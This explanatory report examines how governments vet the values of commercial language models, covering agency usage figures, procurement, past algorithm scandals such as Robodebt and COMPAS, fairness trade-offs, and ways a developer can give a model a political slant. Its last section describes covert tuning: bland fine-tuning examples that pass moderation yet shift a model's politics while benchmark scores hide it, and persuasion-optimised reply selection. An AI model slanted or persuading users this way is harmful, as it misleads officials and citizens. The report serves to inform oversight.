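# Vetting the values of commercial AI models before governments adopt them

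## What does it mean for a government to vet a model's values?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers prompts in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. Public agencies buy access to them from a few companies, and officials use them to summarise reports, draft briefings, search agency files and help process claims. Vetting is the set of checks an agency makes before it relies on a model, including reading the vendor's documents, running tests and writing conditions into the contract. Agencies have long vetted software for security, cost and reliability. Language models' answers also contain judgements about what matters and which sources to believe, and these are harder to vet.

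Value alignment here means the fit between the priorities and judgements a model shows in its answers and those its public user may lawfully act on. This definition does not depend on whether a model can hold opinions. It allows for political priorities, since an elected government may lawfully prefer one policy to another, and a benefits agency has to apply the eligibility rules its legislature passed whether or not a model's developer likes them. The agency needs to find out whether the model has a slant, meaning a consistent tilt toward one political side or interest, whatever the cause. Political tuning is the narrower case in which a developer or vendor gives the model that slant on purpose. In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025 set two purchasing standards for LLMs, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, called the Unbiased AI Principles. The White House's Office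 of Management and Budget (OMB) then issued instructions to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

### How widely agencies use these models

US civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at 70 percent. The percentages differ because the 2024 counts differ. GovExec gives 1,757 uses for that year, while Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) gives 2,133. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its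 spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reports more than what it does. About half of all entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The inventory covers all kinds of AI, including image analysis and predictive modelling, and there are fewer figures on language models alone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 11 agencies and found 32 uses of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or sound, in 2023 and 282 in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies 61 percent of the 282 uses as internal support work, such as improving written communications and summarising reports, 15 percent as government services and 9 percent as health. GovExec reports that Microsoft's Copilot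 assistant appears in 102 entries of the 2025 inventory and Anthropic's Claude in 25, though the Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

Counting entries understates the scale of use, since one entry can cover a chatbot used by a whole department. FedScoop reported that, according to Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

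The Pentagon runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within days of Harper's article, gives a higher figure. The two figures conflict if they count the same thing, but either would mean that more than half the workforce has tried the platform. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that officials have described using AI to write reports for Congress.

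Federal agencies use AI for some politically sensitive work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's listed AI uses, or 52 percent, support service delivery and benefits processing, and that 170 of the Justice Department's support law enforcement. FedScoop reports that one office at the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI tools to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

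### From training text to the official's desk

A commercial model reaches an official through seven layers, and no single party controls them all.

The developer first gathers an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other writing, then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting which words come next. The developer alone decides what goes into the collection and seldom describes it in detail. Hickok cites OpenAI, which describes GPT-5's training data only as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and trainers.

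Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. People or other models rate sample answers, the developer writes rules and examples, and further training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. Here the developer decides what the model refuses and how it handles contested questions. OpenAI publishes its rulebook, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that no customer can override and a larger set of defaults. OpenAI's instructions rank first, followed by those of the company building on the model, then the user's. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company and the user may override most of the guidelines, and the model should avoid "steering users with an agenda".

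The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and the user often never sees it. Whoever runs the service writes it, whether that is the developer, another firm or the agency. They can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers and block or replace some of them. The company hosting the model usually runs them, though an agency can add its own. Hickok reports that the government has stated it has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers" on USAi, a shared platform where federal staff can use several companies' models.

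Many agencies buy a model through another firm. A reseller passes on access to the model. An integrator builds the model into its own product, such as a word processor or a case-management system, and adds its own system prompt and often a search tool that fetches documents for the model. One company may be developer, vendor and integrator at once. An agency can also handle delivery itself, as the Pentagon does with the custom version of ChatGPT described in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

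The agency's settings form the sixth layer. The agency picks the model and sometimes the version, connects internal files and decides which staff get access. The official controls the last layer by wording the question, reading the answer and choosing what to keep. Agencies commonly rely on that official to catch problems from the earlier layers. But in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an information-technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

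### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose an official in a social services department asks for a two-page summary of the evidence on requiring benefit recipients to work, and the research is mixed. Some evaluations find that employment rises, while others find that it doesn't change and that many eligible people lose payments over missed paperwork.

Wording can bias the summary even when every fact in it is correct. If the rolls fell by a fifth after the rule began, the model might write that a fifth of recipients "left the programme", "moved off benefits" or "lost their support". Its training text affects which phrase it is most likely to use, because a model tends to reproduce common phrasing. Post-training could add to the bias if the people rating sample answers preferred one set of terms, or if they rewarded answers that introduced one side's results with "studies show" and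 the other's with "advocates claim".

The choice of sources depends heavily on the system prompt and the integrator. A seemingly harmless instruction to prefer government statistics could exclude university trials. A search tool might return ten documents from several hundred, eight of them from one think tank with a well-indexed website. A faithful summary of those ten would lean towards the think tank's views, even if the developer had done nothing to cause it. The agency can also skew the model's summaries by connecting it to a file store that holds only the current leadership's memos.

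Omissions are the hardest to catch. A filter meant to block distressing material could remove a passage on what happened to disabled recipients. The summary might leave out the lost payments and still contain no false sentence, so an official who checks every claim against its source will find no errors. Only an official who already knew the literature, and so had less need of the summary, could notice the gap.

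The official's prompt also matters, because a request for "the evidence that work requirements raise employment" can lead even a balanced model to give a one-sided answer. The National Archives advised in August 2026 that AI use does not automatically create a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*), so the prompt and first draft may not survive for later review.

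### Unequal treatment, slant and vendor control

The work-requirements summary illustrates slant in analysis or advice, one of several concerns an agency may have. Another is unequal treatment of groups in a decision. For example, a model that helps sort benefit claims might rate similar applicants differently by race, sex or age. Vendor control is also a concern, because a model that passes every test in March may behave differently after an update in June, or the vendor may restrict or withdraw it when the agency has no quick substitute.

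A model can do well on a test for unequal treatment and still have a political slant, which a buyer could easily miss. In a common test, evaluators make two versions of one case file that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then compare the model's scores, *a* and *b*. The difference, *a* − *b*, stays near zero if the model treats the two alike. If a political slant makes the model harsher or more lenient toward all applicants by an amount *t*, the scores become *a* + *t* and *b* + *t*. Their difference is still *a* − *b*, so the test doesn't detect the slant.

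Testers can't use the name-change test on the policy summary, because it involves no applicant. To find political slant, they need another comparison, such as paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in political side. A tester might ask for the strongest argument for work requirements and the strongest argument against them, then compare the length, sourcing and hedging of the answers. A model could do well on this comparison and still treat applicants unequally, so an agency that cares about both slant and unequal treatment has to run both tests.

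US reporting rules focus on decisions. Agencies must describe their safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out the 2025 form, which covers monitoring for harm to civil rights and an appeal process for affected people but has no field for political slant. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in full deployment lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

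The same guidance lets agencies report first drafts, summaries of long reports, calendar scheduling and travel booking collectively, as long as the uses aren't high-impact. In the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the entry for AI-written first drafts consists of a "Y", the product name M365 Copilot and an estimate of 1 to 100 users. The work-requirements summary would probably get a similar entry, since an official makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that whether AI is the principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the process at all.

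### How a public purchase works

An agency has the most leverage over a vendor while it can still refuse to buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a US federal purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases. Before the award, the agency works out what it needs and issues a solicitation, which states the requirements and invites offers. It then evaluates the offers, negotiates and awards the contract. Contract clauses bind the vendor on matters such as data use and testing, and the agency will struggle to enforce any requirement the contract leaves out. After the award, the agency monitors performance and eventually renews the contract, lets it lapse or holds a new competition.

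Agencies often skip parts of this sequence when they buy AI. They can order from standing contracts for which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has already approved vendors and agreed prices, some close to zero. Agencies use these contracts because they are faster. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. But the buyer has less say over the terms. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to obtain a generative AI tool for drafting local disaster plans, and its officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

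Sometimes an agency gets AI it never asked for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that met no stated requirement. GSA had not planned to buy a chatbot, so nobody had set conditions for the chatbot's answers.

Agencies can use USAi, which GSA offers for free, to try models and compare chat, coding and document-summary tools before they commit. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

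Renewal gives an agency another chance to vet a model, if its staff have kept notes on it. FEMA decided to use one vendor's damage-assessment model for another 12 months, but its staff had not documented that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. FEMA has since retired the system. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, and commercial developers update their models continually, so the model up for renewal may differ considerably from the one the agency tested before it signed.

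## What did earlier failures of government algorithms show?

Governments used algorithms to score people and calculate debts for years before they bought language models. Some of those systems failed badly enough that parliaments, courts, auditors and journalists later investigated them. Five, none of them an LLM, are unusually well documented. They range from an Australian debt scheme whose legality few officials questioned to a fraud model that Amsterdam examined for years before using it.

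### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed the state. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of APRA, the country's financial regulator. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with tax office records, which covered a whole year. To do this, it spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights, a method officials called income averaging.

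Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The department averages her earnings to $500 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden $500 each time she claimed, and it sends her a bill. An expert who studied the method for the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it effectively assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people outside standard full-time work, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

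The software did this sum correctly, so an ordinary test for programming errors would have found nothing. The mistake was to treat an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, wrote in the preface to its report that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry also heard officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

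Estimates of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme vary with what they count. The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which includes money the government demanded but never collected. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000.

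Robodebt's fault was publicly known long before the scheme ended. Heavy criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. During that time, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the scheme continued for everyone else. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after hearing from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called Robodebt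 "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefits by the risk that they were inaccurate. Inaccuracies can be honest mistakes, but under its anti-fraud policy the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds, according to Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

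Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the result as discrimination through unregulated use of algorithms. It warns about proxies, which are inputs that look neutral but correlate with something like ethnicity. A postal code is the usual example. A model can therefore treat ethnic groups differently even if it has no field for ethnicity.

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a family that, because of the accusation, had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. The couple fell behind, penalties raised the bill from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal. That figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused, but it indicates how much trouble these families were in.

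The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. One parliamentary inquiry established what had happened, and a second examined how it could have happened, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The second inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public, the tax authority had acted unlawfully and the judiciary had offered no protection, NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reported. Redress was slow. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help over children in care. Thirty had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were home again.

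### MiDAS and the automatic fraud finding

Michigan automated its unemployment fraud checks when it was short of money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent, and in 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Contractors built the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013. It also reviewed six years of old claims, so some people faced accusations about benefits from 2007. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's design allowed it to run without human oversight.

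By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found 93 percent of them wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the 93 percent only to findings that no human had reviewed, which fits the other numbers better. Ninety-three percent of all 50,000 cases would be about 46,500 false findings. The state had confirmed a little over 20,000 at that point, and a lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have their findings reversed.

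The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed in 2014 to give people proper notice that they were accused of fraud, which left many unable to appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so that figure is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, but the agency could have treated it as a warning.

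The state kept collecting money after a federal judge ordered it in January 2017 to stop doing so for thousands of workers. Six days after the order, the agency took $212.57 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford employee, and it took more in each of the next two weeks, Bridge Michigan reported. It had already taken more than $14,000 from his wages. The state settled that lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to reforms. It did not agree to compensate workers until October 2022, when it agreed to pay $20 million in a separate class action that workers had filed in 2015. Some of the people it had wrongly accused did not qualify for compensation, according to Michigan Public (2022).

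### COMPAS and the secret formula

COMPAS is a commercial product that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Northpointe developed it to help prison and probation departments plan supervision and treatment. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the statewide tool in 2012, and judges began to see the scores in presentence reports.

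The state accused one of the defendants, Eric Loomis, of driving the car in a shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His report showed high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

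Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't examine how COMPAS had scored him. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the scores and could check the 21 questions and answers attached to them, such as the number of previous arrests. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

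A defendant who can check the inputs still can't find out whether the formula gives one of them too much weight. Loomis, for example, argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor in itself, while the state said the tool only compared each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its account because the method was secret. The court approved the use of gender without establishing which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. They had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

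The court allowed judges to consider the scores only if other factors independently support the sentence, and it required a written warning in every report that includes them. The warning states that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk person, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparity. It adds that nobody had completed a study of the tool's accuracy for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. A judge who reads the warning knows that the score may be unreliable but can't tell how far to discount it.

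Studies elsewhere disagreed on how accurate COMPAS was. New York found the general score satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same system described it as reliable. Abrahamson also cited research in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

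CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) argues that trade secret law should weigh social interests against the owner's, as other kinds of intellectual property law do. The Loomis ruling left Northpointe's formula secret. Northpointe gave ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, the basics of the formula, including that education and employment are among its inputs, but ProPublica reported that the company withheld the calculations.

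### Why two reasonable fairness tests can conflict

Reporters could compare scores with what happened later without needing the formula. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the errors for black and white defendants over two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score.

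Northpointe answered that its scores meant nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own data support this. Among defendants who scored medium or high, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica wrongly included 998 reoffenders in its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this error lowers the 63 and 59 percent figures but barely changes the gap in wrong labels, so it does not settle the dispute.

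Both sides could be right because they used different definitions of fairness. Scores have equal calibration if a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in each group. They have equal error rates if people who don't reoffend are equally likely to be labeled high-risk in each group, and people who do reoffend are equally likely to be labeled low-risk. When a larger share of one group reoffends, scores generally can't meet both standards.

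Suppose a tool labels each person in two groups of 100 as either high-risk or low-risk. The tool is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80 percent of the people labeled high-risk reoffend and 20 percent of those labeled low-risk do.

| | Group A: 50 of 100 reoffend | Group B: 32 of 100 reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50 people, 40 reoffend (80%) | 20 people, 16 reoffend (80%) |
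| Low-risk label | 50 people, 10 reoffend (20%) | 80 people, 16 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Someone in group A who will never reoffend is more than three times as likely to be labelled high-risk as a similar person in group B. The court could narrow the gap by moving ten of group B's low-risk people into the high-risk category. Two of the ten would be expected to reoffend. Of the 68 people in group B who will not reoffend, 12 would then be labelled high-risk, or 18 percent, close to group A's 20 percent. But only 18 of the 30 people labelled high-risk in group B would reoffend, so the label would be right 60 percent of the time in group B, compared with 80 percent in group A.

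Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship as an equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of defendants who reoffend), PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the FPR for black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

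Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. They required that scores be calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. The proof applies equally to human judges and software.

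The theorem does not rule out equal error rates for every calibrated score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a calibrated score with many levels can still produce them once someone turns it into a yes-or-no label at a cut-off. By Chouldechova's equation, though, a "yes" would then be right more often for one group than for the other. Testing cannot settle which inequality is acceptable, so the agency has to decide.

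### Smart Check, the careful attempt

Amsterdam officials knew about these scandals when the city's staff began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes, and officials hoped the model would send them fewer people while finding more faulty applications among those it sent.

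The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and was of a type that let staff inspect how it reached its results. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. It also carried out several formal impact assessments, which the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists. One group, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, objected. It wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop the experiment because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and the method was disproportionate.

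The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city tested it on recent applications before it could affect anyone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* publishes the results by nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
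| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationality almost disappeared. But the gap on the fourth measure grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

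The 2023 pilot used nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The reversal is harder to explain than the extra flags, which Lighthouse suggests arose because the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged around 7 percent of beneficiaries.

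The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own data suggested that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Hilde Weerts, who researches fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. Smart Check is good evidence for that view, but keeping the pilot small also limited the damage. The public register still carries the city's earlier claims that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. Anyone relying on that entry, last changed in September 2025, would miss the pilot's main findings.

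### What carries over to language models

LLM developers withhold most of their training data and much about their post-training, just as Northpointe withheld the weights in COMPAS. Unlike Loomis, an agency can refuse to buy unless the developer discloses this information. But disclosure would reveal less than it would have for COMPAS, because an expert could find the weight on each factor in a scoring formula, while a language model contains billions of numbers with no such labels. Citizens may be worse off than Loomis, who could at least check his 21 answers. Someone who loses out after an official reads a model's slanted briefing may never learn which documents the model used, or that a model was involved.

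Officials can defer to an LLM without leaving a trace. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with COMPAS risk scores in about 10 percent of cases and encouraged them to override those scores. An agency can count overrides, and if there are almost none, staff have probably stopped checking the scores. When an LLM writes a summary, officials edit sentences and forward the result, so the agency has no comparable number to track.

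The value of testing before purchase depends on what the buyer tests. Robodebt did its sums correctly but had no sound legal basis. Smart Check passed the city's bias test on old applications but failed on new ones. These failures are a reason to pilot an LLM on the agency's own work, with someone authorized to end the pilot, and to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model. The developer's general scores are a weaker guide to how the model will perform in a particular office.

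Redress could be even slower when an AI model slants a policy summary. Robodebt and MiDAS sent people bills or took their wages, so the victims knew they had been affected, and their appeals and lawsuits helped expose the fault. A slanted summary produces no notice that anyone could appeal, and its effect may be spread across everyone the policy touches. The laws governments have passed in response to these scandals mostly concern decisions about individuals.

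Of the methods used to examine these earlier systems, statistical tests apply least well to LLMs. COMPAS and Smart Check each had one task, and somebody could later record whether the prediction had come true. Those records were imperfect, since an arrest isn't the same as a crime and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were partly subjective, but they allowed outsiders to calculate error rates without seeing inside the system. An LLM might both draft speeches and compare housing policies, and no later event reveals whether a comparison was fair. Testers have to define a fair answer before they can count unfair ones, and people with different politics will define it differently.

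These cases also offer little guidance on political tuning by a vendor. Robodebt and the Dutch fraud hunt were shaped by the governments' own desire to recover money and catch cheats, which a check on the supplier's politics would have missed.

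## How can political tuning enter a model and reach an official decision?

A developer or vendor can give a language model a political slant at almost every stage from the training text to the output an official reads. The routes differ in what they cost, how precisely they steer the model and what evidence an investigator could find afterwards. The rough comparison below leaves out motive because each route can also produce an unintended slant.

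| Route | Cost | Precision | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training text | Very high, because a change means training the model again | Low | Data-selection records, which the developer holds |
| Rater instructions and written principles | Moderate | Medium, mostly tone and general attitude | Guidelines and rating records |
| Fine-tuning on slanted examples | Low, sometimes 50 to 200 examples | High on the chosen topic, with spillover onto others | A small data file, easy to delete |
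| Adjusting the model's internals as it runs | Low for whoever hosts the model | Medium | Code on the host's servers |
| System prompt | Almost nothing | High for topic and wording, but erratic | A short text, if the operator keeps old versions |
| Retrieval sources | Low | High on the topics the sources cover | Search logs and cited links |
| Filters | Low | High for blocking a topic, useless for adding an argument | Visible refusals, but no sign of silent removals |

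### Tilting what the model learns

Most training text isn't political. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open models and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In Dolma 3, the four-terabyte collection that supplied most of the OLMo 3 model's training data, 3.84 percent of documents leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios of 1.7 to 6.3. The classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when checked against human labels, so the true gap may be wider.

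The team also compared the training text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove the text caused the answers. But most of the models already showed the pattern before post-training, so post-training is unlikely to be the main reason for it. A developer could equalise the left and right counts in Dolma 3 by discarding fewer than 2 percent of its documents. Predicting how this would change the answers is much harder, and the developer would have to retrain the model to find out.

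Some developers choose training text on political grounds and say so publicly. The team behind TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered its Russian-language data to remove state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law has suppressed dissenting views on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web text disproportionately reflects the state's position. A European agency might welcome that choice, and it can examine the reasons for it, which it couldn't do if the developer had kept its filtering rules private.

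Post-training uses far less text. OLMo 3's set of example conversations takes up 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth the size of Dolma 3, and contains more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Developers can also introduce a political slant at this stage through the written principles they give raters. The effect of a neutral-looking instruction, such as one to mark down "unsupported generalisations", depends on which generalisations the raters think are unsupported.

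Developers can also use ratings to steer a model's replies after training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the user's belief. They then generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. For a small open model, this raised the average change in users' opinions from about 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. For commercial models, the gain was about 0.6 points. A vendor could use the same method to select replies for agreement with a political position, without changing the underlying model.

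### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples, usually to adapt a model to one task. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether bland examples on one subject could shift the political lean of a model's answers on others. They took 200 economics questions and had Claude write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each. The answers used dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of each response from 0 to 1.

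| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other topics (plus is left, minus is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant | 50 | +0.152 |

The workplace examples matter most for agencies, because an integrator could easily write similar ones while building a personnel assistant. These examples, which framed individual complaints in terms of wider structures and compliance rules, moved the model nearly as far left as the economics answers that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. Scores on a standard maths test stayed within one percentage point for all the political versions, so an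 agency that checked only whether the model still worked would not notice the political shift.

Some of the shifted answers were extreme. One right-trained version attributed most of the gap in test scores between black and white Americans to genes. When the team asked the left-trained version for the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistribution usually needs violence or a credible threat of it. The team got many of these answers with leading questions, so the average shifts are a better guide to ordinary use.

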